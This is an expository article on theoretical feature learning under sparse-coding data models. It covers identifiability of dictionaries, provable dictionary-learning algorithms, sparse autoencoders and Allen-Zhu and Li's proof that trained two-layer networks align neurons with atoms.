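# Provable feature learning under sparse-coding models of data

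## The sparse coding model and what it means to recover a feature

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. In trained networks, researchers often find neurons that respond to a recognisable pattern in the input, such as an eye, a tyre or the outline of a bird. Programmers don't specify these patterns, which are called *features*. The network learns them during training, a long series of small automatic corrections. For some years theorists have tried to prove that training finds the features the data contain.

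Such a proof needs a definition of "really contain", which photographs do not provide. Theorists therefore specify how to generate data from explicit features, and prove theorems about networks trained on that data. They usually use the sparse coding model, in which each input is a sum of a few patterns from a large stock, plus noise.

### The model

In symbols,

x = Mz + ξ.

Here x is the input, a list of d numbers (the brightness of d pixels, say), and is all the learner gets. M is the *dictionary*, a table with d rows and D columns. Each column Mⱼ is an *atom*, a list of d numbers that gives one hidden feature direction. The *code* z has D entries, and zⱼ is the strength of atom j in this input. The code is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero. The product Mz is the sum z₁M₁ + z₂M₂ + … + z_D M_D, and ξ is noise.

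Take d = D = 4 and these atoms:

- M₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1)
- M₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)
- M₃ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)
- M₄ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

Each atom has length 1, and any two are perpendicular, meaning their inner product (multiply entry by entry, then add) is zero. Suppose the code is z = (2, 0, 1, 0), so that atoms 1 and 3 are active. Then Mz = 2M₁ + M₃ = (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5). Adding noise of (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1) gives the input x = (1.6, 1.4, 0.5, 0.6). None of the entries of x is close to zero, but its inner products with the four atoms are 2.05, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.15, which are close to the entries of z. Anyone who knows M can therefore estimate z from x. The hard problem is to find M from many samples of x.

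The theorems make quite different assumptions about each symbol. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) takes as many atoms as input dimensions and makes them exactly perpendicular, as in the example. The entries of z are independent and symmetric around zero, and about k of the d entries are non-zero, with k somewhat below √d. The main results are stated for the special case k = d^0.36, so an input with 10,000 dimensions has roughly 28 active atoms (ignoring constants). *Toward Understanding the Feature Learning Process of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Wen and Li, 2021) gives the input many more dimensions than there are atoms and lets the noise vector be far longer than the signal. Active atoms still stand out because the noise is spread over all directions. Along any one atom, the noise contributes something of order 1/√D, where D is the number of atoms (ignoring logarithmic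 factors), while an active atom contributes about 1.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, instead allow more atoms than dimensions. The atoms then cannot all be perpendicular, so the model requires only *incoherence*, meaning that different atoms are nearly perpendicular. The codes have no negative entries, and the model has no noise term.

The idea comes from neuroscience. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, conjectured that any natural image can be represented by a small number of descriptors from a large set. They cut 16 × 16 pixel patches out of ten photographs of the American northwest and fitted 192 basis functions (atoms) by minimising the reconstruction error plus a penalty on codes that spread activity over many entries. Most of the resulting functions were small, oriented,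 edge-like patches, much like the patterns to which simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond. Principal components analysis, the standard method of the time, did not produce such functions. Their method also recovered the known sparse components of artificial images. It solved a separate optimisation problem to find the code of each image, unlike a modern neural network.

### The network and its training

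Most of the proofs concern a small network with one hidden layer, known as a two-layer network:

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − bᵢ).

Neuron i takes the inner product of the input x with its d-dimensional weight vector wᵢ, subtracts a bias bᵢ, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network sums the results using output weights aᵢ. Allen-Zhu and Li fix every aᵢ at 1 and pair each neuron with a mirror image that responds when the input points along −wᵢ.

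Since wᵢ has as many entries as x, it is in the same space as the atoms, and we can compare its direction with theirs. The natural measure is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.

The bias acts as a threshold. Suppose four neurons have the four atoms of the example as their weights, each with a bias of 0.5. Their outputs on x are 1.55, 0, 0.45 and 0, so the two small readings, which were pure noise, are gone. This matters little with four atoms. But with 10,000 atoms and 28 active ones, any model that adds all the readings together includes almost 10,000 noise readings, and Allen-Zhu and Li point out that once the noise is large enough, no linear classifier can predict the labels with any useful accuracy. A threshold removes the noise, but it works well only if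 the neuron points along an atom, and this pushes training towards the atoms.

The network is trained by gradient descent. The weights start at random values, and each step moves them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, where the loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are. In 10,000 dimensions, a random neuron typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with a given atom, and for most neurons the best match among 10,000 atoms is only about 0.04. A recovery theorem has to show that gradient descent raises neurons' best cosine similarity with an atom to nearly 1.

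### Kernel regime and feature learning

It need not do so. If a network is extremely wide, or starts with large weights, training can drive the loss down while each individual weight hardly moves. In this *kernel regime* (or lazy regime) a first-order approximation describes the whole of training. With aᵢ = 1 and wᵢ⁰ for the starting weights, it reads

f(x) ≈ f⁰(x) + Σᵢ ⟨wᵢ − wᵢ⁰, x⟩ · 1[⟨wᵢ⁰, x⟩ ≥ bᵢ],

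where f⁰ is the network at the start and the last factor is 1 if the neuron was on at the start and 0 if it was off. The on–off pattern depends on the random starting weights alone. What remains is a linear model on a fixed set of random features, and the similarity measure that these features define is the *neural tangent kernel*. Wen and Li describe this regime as "merely linear regression over prescribed feature map".

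In the *feature learning* regime, the weights move far from their initial values, and both the on–off patterns and the kernel change. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) measures feature learning by the relative change in the kernel from the start to the end of training. Recovery proofs generally start from very small weights to reach this regime, but *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) notes that even then, a mismatch in weight size between layers can lead to the lazy regime.

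Only feature learning can find atoms, almost by definition, because a neuron that stays at its random start keeps its cosine similarity to the atoms of 0.04 or less, however accurate the network becomes. *Feature Purification* gives an example in which the kernel model is accurate. Without noise, the labels are linearly separable and the kernel model classifies clean inputs easily, failing only when an adversary may perturb them slightly. So good accuracy is not evidence that a network has found the atoms.

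There are also tasks on which fixed features fail outright. Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, generate inputs from a dictionary and let the label depend on how many of k relevant atoms are present. They prove that for some task in this family any linear model on N fixed features has a loss of at least p(1 − √(2N)·B/2ᵏ), where p is the frequency of the irrelevant atoms and B caps the size of the model's weights. To beat p by a real margin, N or B must grow exponentially with k, whereas a two-layer network of polynomial size succeeds. They also ran a simulation with 100 atoms, 5 of them relevant, in which the network reached high test accuracy and the kernel and random-feature versions of it did significantly worse. (At k = 5 the bound has little force, so the simulation is evidence in its own right.)

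However, after two gradient steps the neurons in that simulation had aligned with the *sum* of the relevant atoms, with cosine similarity above 0.99, rather than with individual atoms. The sum of five perpendicular unit vectors has a cosine similarity of only about 0.45 with each of them. The label depended only on the count, so the sum was the useful direction. So feature learning is necessary for recovery, but a network can learn excellent features for its task without recovering any of the atoms.

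*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes that the lazy regime lacks features altogether. It proposes defining features there as statistical correlations between data points, which do change during training. The paper accepts that individual weights stay at their initial values in the limit of infinite width, so the point about weight vectors and atoms still holds.

### What counts as recovery

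A training method recovers the dictionary if, for every atom Mⱼ, some neuron i ends up with

|⟨wᵢ, Mⱼ⟩| / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖Mⱼ‖) ≥ 1 − o(1),

where ‖·‖ is length and o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as the problem grows.

The definition ignores the order and scale of the atoms because the data cannot determine them. Swapping two columns of M and the matching entries of z leaves every x unchanged, as does doubling an atom and halving its entry in every code. The definition also ignores sign, through the absolute value in the formula, because if codes may be positive or negative, flipping the signs of an atom and its entries changes nothing. Models with non-negative codes, like that of Chen and colleagues, do fix the sign. Whether the data determine everything else is the question of *identifiability*.

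This definition requires some neuron to match each atom but does not constrain the other neurons. A network with 2,000 neurons can recover all of 256 atoms while most of its neurons match no atom. Experimenters therefore report both the feature recovery rate, which is the share of atoms that some neuron matches, and the maximum cosine similarity of a neuron, which is its cosine similarity with the nearest atom. The o(1) term in the definition does not set a threshold for a network of any particular size, so experimenters must choose a cut-off. In one set of simulations with 48 dimensions, Chen and colleagues counted an atom as recovered if a neuron's cosine similarity with it reached 0.946.

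### Sparse autoencoders

Chen and colleagues do not study a classifier. A *sparse autoencoder* is a wide network with one hidden layer that researchers train to rebuild its own input while only a few hidden units are active. The input is usually an activation vector from inside a language model. The hope is that such a vector is itself a sparse sum of feature directions, more of them than it has dimensions (*superposition*). In the version that Chen and colleagues use, the output is

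x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x − b₀⟩ + bᵢ),

where b₀ centres the data, bᵢ is now added and usually negative, and aᵢ is a scale. Each hidden unit, or *latent*, thus has a direction wᵢ that both detects a feature and writes it back into the output; many other versions keep separate encoder and decoder directions. Training minimises ½‖x̂ − x‖² together with something that enforces sparsity. That may be a penalty λ Σᵢ ‖wᵢ‖ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x − b₀⟩ + bᵢ), or a rule that keeps only the K largest activations (TopK). In terms of the sparse coding model, the latents' activations should play the part of z and their directions the part of the atoms.

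### What the different kinds of evidence can show

The evidence about recovery comes in four kinds, and Chen and colleagues happen to supply an example of each.

A *proof about training* shows that a particular algorithm finds the atoms under given assumptions. One paper proves that a simplified version of its algorithm aligns at least one neuron with each atom in a constant number of steps, provided that the atoms are random Gaussian vectors, the network is wide enough and the threshold lies in a certain range. The simplifications are substantial, since the biases are fixed and the outputs are so small that neurons do not influence one another. When the conditions fail, the theorem does not determine whether the algorithm will find the atoms, and the paper's simulations succeeded in some settings that the theorem does not cover.

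A *uniqueness proof* shows that no other dictionary satisfying the same conditions could have produced the same data, except by reordering or rescaling the atoms or splitting one atom into several parts. It involves no algorithm, so it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find that dictionary. But without uniqueness, it makes little sense to speak of the true features.

In an *experiment with planted features*, the researcher generates data from a known M, trains the network and counts the atoms it recovered. This works at realistic sizes and with unsimplified algorithms, and it can expose failures. With 256 planted atoms, recovery fell sharply once the highest *co-occurrence* (the share of one feature's appearances in which another given feature also appears) came near 1/16, about the limit the theory predicts. But the data are synthetic, so the result applies to real activations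 only to the extent that they resemble the synthetic data.

In a *measurement on a trained network*, M is unknown, so researchers cannot compute the cosine similarity that defines recovery. They use substitutes such as reconstruction error, sparsity and agreement between runs. Chen and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders from three different random starts on activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and counted the latents that had a close match in every other run. TopK autoencoders did worst. If every run had found all the atoms and nothing else, the latents would have matched one for one, so disagreement is evidence against recovery. Agreement is weaker evidence of recovery, because several runs can settle on the same wrong directions, as all the neurons in the simulation of Shi and colleagues could settle on the same sum.

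## Proofs that the hidden features can be determined from the data

Put N inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and their codes as the columns of a matrix Z. Without noise, the sparse coding model becomes X = MZ. But for any invertible matrix Q,

X = MZ = (MQ)(Q⁻¹Z),

so the atoms in MQ, used with the codes in Q⁻¹Z, reproduce every input exactly. Reconstruction error cannot tell M from MQ, however many inputs there are. Something else has to exclude the alternatives, and in this literature it is usually the sparsity of Z.

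Whether any algorithm can compute the dictionary in reasonable time is a separate question from whether the dictionary is unique and whether training finds it. By 2015, researchers had proved uniqueness and computability for idealised data, but these proofs barely covered gradient descent from a random start.

### Rotated atoms in two dimensions

Take two perpendicular atoms in the plane, M₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and M₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), and let Q rotate them by 45 degrees. The rotated atoms are (M₁ + M₂)/√2 = (0.14, 0.99) and (M₂ − M₁)/√2 = (−0.99, 0.14). The code (2, 0) in the old atoms and the code (1.41, −1.41) in the new ones both reproduce the input x = 2M₁ = (1.6, 1.2) perfectly.

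Suppose the entries of each code are independent standard Gaussians. The density of (z₁, z₂) is then proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so a scatter plot of the inputs is a round cloud. The rotated codes are also independent standard Gaussians. The wrong dictionary therefore reproduces every input and satisfies every assumption about the codes, so no amount of data can rule it out.

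Now suppose that each entry is zero with probability 0.9. About 81% of the inputs are at the origin, 18% are on one of two lines through it, and 1% are elsewhere. The lines run along the atoms M₁ and M₂, so we can see their directions in a plot of the inputs. The rotated atoms can still reproduce every input, but they need two active atoms for each point on the lines, where the true atoms need one. If we require the sparsest codes, only the order, sign and length of the atoms remain undetermined.

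Independent component analysis (ICA), an older method for unmixing signals, can determine the hidden features without sparsity, as long as the code entries are independent and not Gaussian. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) point out in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* that for independent entries, the classical ICA results already make the problem solvable with unlimited data. Allen-Zhu and Li assume independent entries, so they could rely on either sparsity or independence. But features in photographs are not independent (an eye usually comes with a nose), and some uniqueness theorems based on sparsity do not require independence.

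### The spark condition

Suppose first that we know the dictionary M and want the codes. Call a code k-sparse if at most k of its entries are non-zero. The *spark condition* is that any 2k atoms are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Under this condition, an input has at most one k-sparse code. If z and z′ are both k-sparse codes of the same input, then M(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, the spark condition implies that z = z′.

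The condition allows more atoms than dimensions. For example, three unit atoms in the plane, at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, satisfy it for k = 1 because no two are parallel. They fail it for k = 2 because the atom at 60 degrees is the sum of the other two, so an input equal to that atom has two 2-sparse codes, (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). When there are more atoms than dimensions, the condition requires 2k to be at most d, because any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent.

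Even when atoms are linearly independent, they can be so close to dependent that two very different codes give nearly the same input. This matters for any method that tolerates some reconstruction error. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some fixed dictionaries, every continuous encoder that reconstructs the data to a given tolerance has an equally accurate alternative that switches on different atoms for a positive share of inputs. The proof shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that the ones learned in practice are among them.

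The usual safeguard is the *restricted isometry property*, which requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Mz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every k-sparse z and some small δ. In words, any k atoms must be nearly perpendicular as a group. Nobody can check this directly for a large dictionary. With 10,000 atoms and 28 active ones, there are about 3 × 10⁸² groups to check. Nelson and colleagues therefore require it only for the combinations of atoms that occur in the data.

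### When the data fix the dictionary

The problem is harder when both M and Z are unknown. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, show that the spark condition is still enough if the inputs are numerous and varied. Any dictionary that reproduces the inputs with k-sparse codes then equals M up to the order and scale of its columns.

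To prove the case k = 1, suppose the inputs are the D atoms themselves, and B is another dictionary with D columns that gives each input a code with only one non-zero entry. Each atom must then be a multiple of some column of B. Two atoms cannot share a column, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the spark condition forbids. So each column of B is a multiple of exactly one atom.

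For larger k the argument uses subspaces. All inputs with the same k active atoms lie in the k-dimensional subspace that those atoms span. If there are enough such inputs, a counting argument shows that at least k of them have codes in B with the same active columns, and those k columns must span the same subspace. Intersecting these subspaces then isolates single atoms. For example, the plane through M₁ and M₂ meets the plane through M₁ and M₃ only in the line along M₁, so B must have a column on that line. B doesn't have to satisfy the spark condition, whereas an earlier proof by Aharon and co-authors assumed it for both dictionaries.

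These theorems use an enormous number of inputs. Uniqueness holds with probability one if we draw k + 1 random codes for every possible set of k active atoms, which takes (k + 1) × (D choose k) inputs. For 100 atoms with 5 active, that is about 450 million. If the active sets are also random, a guarantee with 99% confidence takes a hundred times as many. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer mention experiments in which far fewer inputs were enough.

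Spielman and colleagues get a much smaller number for a more special case, with as many atoms as dimensions, an invertible M, and code entries that are non-zero independently with probability θ. They look at the rows of Z instead of its columns, where row j lists the strength of atom j in every input. Since M is invertible, the rows of X and the rows of Z span the same space, and the rows of every rival code matrix lie in that space. Adding rows of Z together makes them less sparse. If two rows are each non-zero in 10% of places, for example, their sum is non-zero in about 19%. With high probability, a single row has at most (10/9)θN non-zero entries, while any combination of two or more has over (11/9)θN. So the sparsest vectors in the space are the rows of Z, and a rival with equally sparse rows can only reorder and rescale them.

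This argument needs a constant times d log d inputs, where d is the number of atoms. For 100 atoms, d log d is about 460. When only about one atom is active per input, any method needs at least on the order of d log d inputs, because every atom has to appear at least once.

These theorems imply that any algorithm, including a neural network, that reproduces enough inputs exactly with k-sparse codes has found the true atoms. The result does not cover noisy data, and the inputs must contain the atoms in varied combinations. If two atoms always appear together with independent Gaussian strengths, the data determine the plane spanned by the atoms but not the atoms themselves, because the rotation problem recurs within that plane. Nelson and colleagues therefore replace Hillar and Sommer's full set of combinations with the assumptions that no two atoms always occur together and that any given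 atom is sometimes the only one that two inputs share.

A recovered dictionary may also look meaningless, so visible structure in the atoms is a poor test of recovery, at least when the input has been scrambled first. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment on 16 × 16 patches of natural images, which the experimenters first compressed to half their size with a random matrix. The atoms learned from the compressed patches looked like random noise, but correlating the codes with the original patches produced the edge-like functions of Olshausen and Field.

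### Sparsity in nonlinear representation learning

Features in a photograph don't simply add, so a more realistic model is x = g(z), where g is an invertible nonlinear function. The theory of this model is called *nonlinear ICA*. The ambiguity is worse here than in the linear case. If we rotate each point of the round Gaussian cloud by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, the new cloud has the same density. Its two coordinates are again independent Gaussians, but each is now a nonlinear blend of the original two. Since we can turn any continuous variable into a Gaussian one by stretching its axis, the same construction works for all independent continuous codes. So independence, which is enough to unmix a linear sum of non-Gaussian signals, is not enough to recover the codes in the nonlinear case.

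Sparsity helps here too. If at most one entry of z is non-zero at a time, the inputs lie on two smooth curves that cross. Any smooth invertible change of variables that keeps the codes 1-sparse must then map each axis to an axis. This rules out stirring, which bends the axes into spirals. Each latent variable is still determined only up to a stretching of its own axis.

Other kinds of information also reduce the ambiguity. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) summarises results on nonlinear ICA in which a trained network recovers the latent variables up to an unknown linear map, and stronger results that use correlations over time to separate the individual variables. When the linear map is unknown, recovering the individual latents is again the problem X = MZ. A second, sparse decomposition of the network's representation can solve it if the latents are sparse and the map satisfies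 the spark condition. Zhou and Klindt take this approach for classifiers.

The latents need not be sparse if each task depends on only a few of them. Suppose a network's representation is h = Lz, where z is the vector of latents and L is an unknown invertible matrix, and researchers fit linear readouts of h for many tasks. Task t has the target ⟨vₜ, z⟩, where vₜ is mostly zeros. This target equals ⟨(L⁻¹)ᵀvₜ, h⟩, so the readout weights for each task are a sparse linear combination of the columns of (L⁻¹)ᵀ. This is the sparse coding model with tasks in place of inputs, so the uniqueness theorems apply, but they require many varied tasks.

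A third possibility is *structural sparsity*, where each observed variable depends on only a few latents. If M₁ = (1, 0) and M₂ = (0, 1), each coordinate of x depends on one latent. Rotating the atoms by anything other than a multiple of 90° makes both coordinates depend on both latents. Searching for the dictionary with the most zeros therefore finds the right atoms, even when the codes are Gaussian. If the true atoms are not sparse, the same search returns the wrong ones.

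### Algorithms built to find the dictionary

Spielman and colleagues turned their uniqueness argument into an algorithm, which they believed was the first efficient one with a proof. Every row of Z is a combination wᵀX of the rows of X, so we could search for the w that gives wᵀX the most zeros, but that search is intractable in general. They instead minimized the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and excluded the useless answer w = 0 by requiring ⟨w, r⟩ = 1 for a chosen vector r. This gives a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

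The method depends on the choice of r. If r is one of the inputs, the program tends to return the row of the strongest atom in that input. Solving the program once for each input yields many candidate rows, and the algorithm keeps the sparsest ones that are linearly independent. If all active atoms have the same strength, no atom stands out, so a second version sets r to the sum of two inputs. If the two inputs share exactly one atom, that atom often stands out in the sum.

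The proof requires more than about d² log² d inputs and at most a small multiple of √d active atoms per input. For d = 10,000 this means several billion inputs and a linear program for each, whereas uniqueness needs only about 92,000 inputs (ignoring constants in both cases). Spielman and colleagues conjecture that the algorithm also succeeds with the smaller number. However, the algorithm itself needs a limit on active atoms. Beyond roughly √(d log d) per input, a blend of all the atoms in r scores better than any single atom, and the single-input version fails with high probability. The theory also assumes no noise and no more atoms than dimensions, so it does not cover superposition.

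Arora, Ge and colleagues (2015), in *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding*, allow more atoms than dimensions, up to a constant multiple. Their atoms must be incoherent, with inner products of at most μ/√d. The number of active atoms may be up to a small multiple of √d/(μ log d), and any two atoms must occur together about as often as if they were independent. Let W be the current guess at M. Each step computes a code for every input in a batch and then corrects W:

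- ẑ = threshold(Wᵀx)
- W ← W + η · average of (x − Wẑ) sign(ẑ)ᵀ

The threshold sets to zero every entry smaller than half the minimum strength of an active atom, sign(ẑ) replaces each remaining entry with +1 or −1, and η is the step size. Suppose an input has one active atom, so that x = z₁M₁ with z₁ positive, and the column W₁ has length 1 and points almost along M₁. The residual x − Wẑ is then the part of x that W₁ doesn't capture, and adding it to W₁ turns W₁ towards M₁. When several atoms are active, the others contribute errors, but Arora and colleagues show that these nearly cancel on average, leaving an error of order k/d.

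The analysis compares the procedure with the easier problem of finding M when the true codes are known. That problem is convex, so gradient descent solves it. The algorithm does not have the true codes, but as long as W is close to M, the threshold picks out the right atoms with the right signs, and this is enough for every step to point roughly toward the minimum of the convex problem. The squared error of each column then shrinks by a constant factor per step until the column is within about √(k/d) of its atom. With d = 10,000 and k = 28, that distance is about 0.05, a cosine similarity of about 0.999. A modified rule makes the remaining error negligible.

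### The warm start

The theorem requires every column of W to start within a small multiple of 1/log d of its atom. If d = 10,000 and the multiple is 1, each column must start within a distance of 0.11, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.994. A typical random column has a cosine similarity of 0.04 with its closest atom.

The rule does not change W from a random start. If active atoms have strength 1, the threshold is 0.5. The inner product of a random column with an input is a sum of 28 terms, each about 0.01 in size with a random sign, so it is roughly 0.05. Nothing passes the threshold, so ẑ and the correction to W are both zero. A lower threshold would let the columns move, but the codes would then be almost unrelated to the true ones, and the comparison with the convex problem would no longer hold.

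Arora and colleagues therefore use a separate procedure for initialization. It picks two inputs u and v and gives every other input y the weight ⟨y, u⟩⟨y, v⟩, which tends to be large when y shares an atom with both. If u and v have exactly one atom in common, that atom dominates the weighted average of the matrices yyᵀ, and the top singular vector of this average is close to the atom. The procedure repeats this for many pairs, keeps a vector only when the largest singular value is clearly larger than the second, and discards duplicates. It does not require the number of atoms in advance.

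A follow-up, *Provably Accurate Double-Sparse Coding* (2017), uses the same two-part design for dictionaries whose atoms are themselves mostly zeros. Its algorithm runs faster and needs fewer samples. But the iterative part still converges only if it starts near the true dictionary, and the starting point must now also have its zeros in the right places. The guarantee covers only atoms with about log d non-zero entries.

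### Why none of these algorithms describes ordinary training

The linear programs have no neurons or weights that change gradually, so they don't explain how a network learns. The rule of Arora and colleagues is more like a network. It has thresholded units, stores its estimate of the features as weights, and nearly describes a sparse autoencoder that uses the same directions for reading and writing. They designed it to be "neurally plausible", so that a simple circuit could carry it out.

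Still, ordinary training differs from this rule. Gradient descent follows the gradient of a loss, whereas the rule replaces the codes in that gradient with their signs and ignores the effect of a change in W on the codes. The rule also needs the minimum strength of an active atom to set its threshold, and it takes fresh samples at every step. It minimises reconstruction error, which favours including every atom in W. A classifier receives only labels, which may favour a sum of atoms instead, as in the simulation of Shi and colleagues. In a remark on their own data model, Allen-Zhu and Li describe the rule as "still far away from training a neural network".

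Arora and colleagues report that simple heuristics, which alternate between estimating the codes and adjusting the dictionary, beat the provable algorithms of the time on speed, sample size and quality, often from random starts. In simulations by Spielman and colleagues, however, a variant of their own algorithm solved nearly every case on random dictionaries with 10 to 60 atoms, while two popular heuristics sometimes got stuck on fairly sparse problems, even with five restarts. Arora and colleagues could not explain why random starts often work but sometimes fail, and they listed the success of random initialisation among the "mysterious properties" left to explore. Five years later, Allen-Zhu and Li wrote that all the existing analyses of such methods still required a carefully picked warm start.

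## Proofs for ordinary supervised training: neurons find atoms and keep a small error

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) train a two-layer network without the warm start, using gradient descent from small random weights and only labels for supervision. They prove that many of its neurons end up pointing almost exactly along single atoms, but that each of these neurons also picks up a small amount of all the other atoms. These small amounts have almost no effect on ordinary inputs, but they allow an attacker to reverse the network's answer with a small, carefully chosen change to the input.

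### The data and the labels

The inputs follow Allen-Zhu and Li's version of the sparse coding model, with d perpendicular atoms and independent code entries, of which about k are non-zero. The proofs allow k up to d^0.499. An active entry has a size between 1/√k and 1. Many are near the lower end, and a given atom reaches full strength in only about one input in d. With d = 10,000 and k = 28, an input has about 28 atoms of strength 0.19 and perhaps one of strength 1. (The numerical examples in this section ignore constants.)

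The label is +1 or −1:

y = sign(⟨w*, z⟩) = sign(w₁*z₁ + w₂*z₂ + … + w_d*z_d).

The label weights wⱼ* are fixed numbers, separate from the neuron weights wᵢ. They are similar in size, so every atom affects the label and none matters much more than another.

Without noise, the network would need only the direction Mw*, the sum of all atoms multiplied by their label weights, because its inner product with Mz is exactly ⟨w*, z⟩. But the noise may be longer than the signal by any constant factor, and then it works much better to take the input's inner product with each atom separately and apply a threshold. If the noise is twice as long as the signal and we treat ⟨w*, z⟩ as Gaussian, a linear classifier along Mw* gets only about 65% of labels right. A classifier that discards inner products below 0.095 (half the minimum strength of an active atom) and adds up the rest gets about 97% right.

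The proof doesn't depend on this advantage, however, because the theorems also hold with no noise at all.

### The network and its bias

The network has d^(1+c) neurons for some small constant c, each paired with a mirror image as before. Training minimises the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), which is small when the output f(x) has the same sign as the label y and is large in magnitude. A penalty on long weight vectors, a version of the usual *weight decay*, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Allen-Zhu and Li also add a little random noise inside each ReLU to smooth out its kink, which simplifies the analysis.

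All neurons share one bias, which is not trained. The algorithm raises it by a fixed amount per step until it is just below 1/√k, the minimum strength of an active atom. If the bias were zero, a neuron and its mirror image would add up to ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u. The network would then be linear, and gradient descent would push every neuron along Mw*. The neurons in the simulation of Shi and colleagues settled on a sum of atoms of this kind.

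Allen-Zhu and Li give two reasons for raising the bias by hand. First, when they trained a real image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, its neurons also became active on fewer inputs as training went on. Second, they report that their analysis extends to trained biases if the noise includes large enough spikes along individual atoms, but they omit that proof because it would be much more complicated.

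### The lottery ticket phase

At the start, each neuron has a small random component, of typical size σ₀, along every atom. Among 10,000 components, the largest is usually about 4σ₀. The shared bias starts slightly higher, at about 4.3σ₀, so a typical neuron has no component that large.

A few neurons do have one. In a network with a million neurons, each atom has on average about nine neurons whose component along it is above 4.3σ₀ and has the same sign as the atom's label weight. Their cosine similarity with the atom is just over 0.043, compared with 0.04 for the usual best match. Allen-Zhu and Li call these neurons lottery winners, after the "lottery ticket" idea that a randomly initialized network already contains the neurons that will matter.

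This small advantage is enough because of the form of the gradient. While the weights are tiny, the push on neuron i along atom j is approximately

½ · E[ y · onᵢ(x) · zⱼ ],

where E is the average over inputs, and onᵢ(x) is 1 if the neuron or its mirror image is active on x and 0 if neither is. Suppose atom j has label weight 1 and appears at full strength, so that zⱼ = 1. A neuron whose component along atom j is above the bias then switches on. The label is positive about 84% of the time, because the atom adds 1 to a sum whose standard deviation is otherwise about 1. So y · zⱼ is positive on average, and by symmetry the same holds when zⱼ = −1. Since the atom reaches full strength in about one input in d, the push is of order 1/d.

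If a neuron's component along atom j is below the bias, atom j alone cannot activate it, even at full strength. The neuron is active only on the few inputs where the other atoms and the noise push it over the bias, and its gradient along atom j is 1/d times that small probability. Components above the bias therefore grow steadily while the rest barely move. The bias also rises, slowly enough that the growing components stay above it but too fast for the others to catch up.

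During this whole phase, classification accuracy stays around 50% because the weights are still too small to produce a meaningful output. But the neurons have already aligned with their atoms, and which neurons are active on which inputs is almost unrelated to the random initialization, so a kernel model cannot describe the process.

The proof also needs every atom to have a winner. Allen-Zhu and Li show that with d^(1+c) neurons, each atom has at least one neuron that wins it alone, and no neuron wins more than a constant number of atoms. These results hold for very large d. At d = 10,000 and c = 0.01, the network would have about 11,000 neurons and the number of winners per atom would drop from nine to about 0.1, so the example above uses a million neurons.

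### The loss falls, and neurons keep their atoms

Once the weights are large enough for the network's output to matter, the loss starts to fall. The winning neurons then stay aligned with their atoms, even if training runs for more than polynomially many steps. Several neurons may be aligned with the same atom, so the proof has to rule out one of them growing without limit while the others shrink away. These neurons receive nearly the same gradient from the loss because they are active on nearly the same inputs. The penalty shrinks long weight vectors proportionally faster than short ones, so their lengths stay within a constant factor of each other.

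To show that the network becomes accurate, Allen-Zhu and Li compare it with an easier problem, much as Arora and colleagues did for their rule. At each step they freeze the current pattern of active neurons, which makes the output linear in the weights and the loss convex. A winner is active almost exactly when its atom is present, so the frozen problem has a good solution: setting each winner's weight to its atom times that atom's label weight reproduces a large multiple of ⟨w*, z⟩. Since each gradient step is a step on the frozen problem, the average loss over the run must come close to that solution's loss. The kernel model, by contrast, freezes the patterns only once, at the random start.

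The argument bounds the average error over steps, which guarantees an error close to zero on at least 99% of the steps. Allen-Zhu and Li remark that more work would extend this to every step.

### Where the dense mixture comes from

As the loss falls, each neuron also moves a little along Mw*, the weighted sum of all atoms. The rate at which gradient descent pushes neuron i in that direction is approximately

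E[ y · ℓ′ · onᵢ(x) · ⟨w*, z⟩ ],

where ℓ′ is a number between 0 and 1 that is large when the network gets the input wrong or is unsure. Since y is the sign of ⟨w*, z⟩, the product y⟨w*, z⟩ is equal to |⟨w*, z⟩| and is never negative. None of the other factors is negative either. The push along Mw* is therefore positive whatever the neuron's weights are, including when they are exactly equal to an atom.

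This does not quite settle the matter, because Mw* includes the neuron's own atom, and the push could come entirely from that part. We also need the rate for each of the other atoms. Take a neuron that starts at exactly M₁, with all label weights equal to +1 or −1:

- *Along M₁*, the push is of order 1/d. The neuron is active whenever atom 1 is present, so it picks up the full correlation between atom 1 and the label.
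- *Along any other atom Mⱼ*, the push is of order (k/d) · (1/d). The neuron is active only on the share k/d of inputs that contain atom 1. On those inputs atom j still has its usual correlation with the label, of order wⱼ*/d, because it sometimes tips the sum from one sign to the other.

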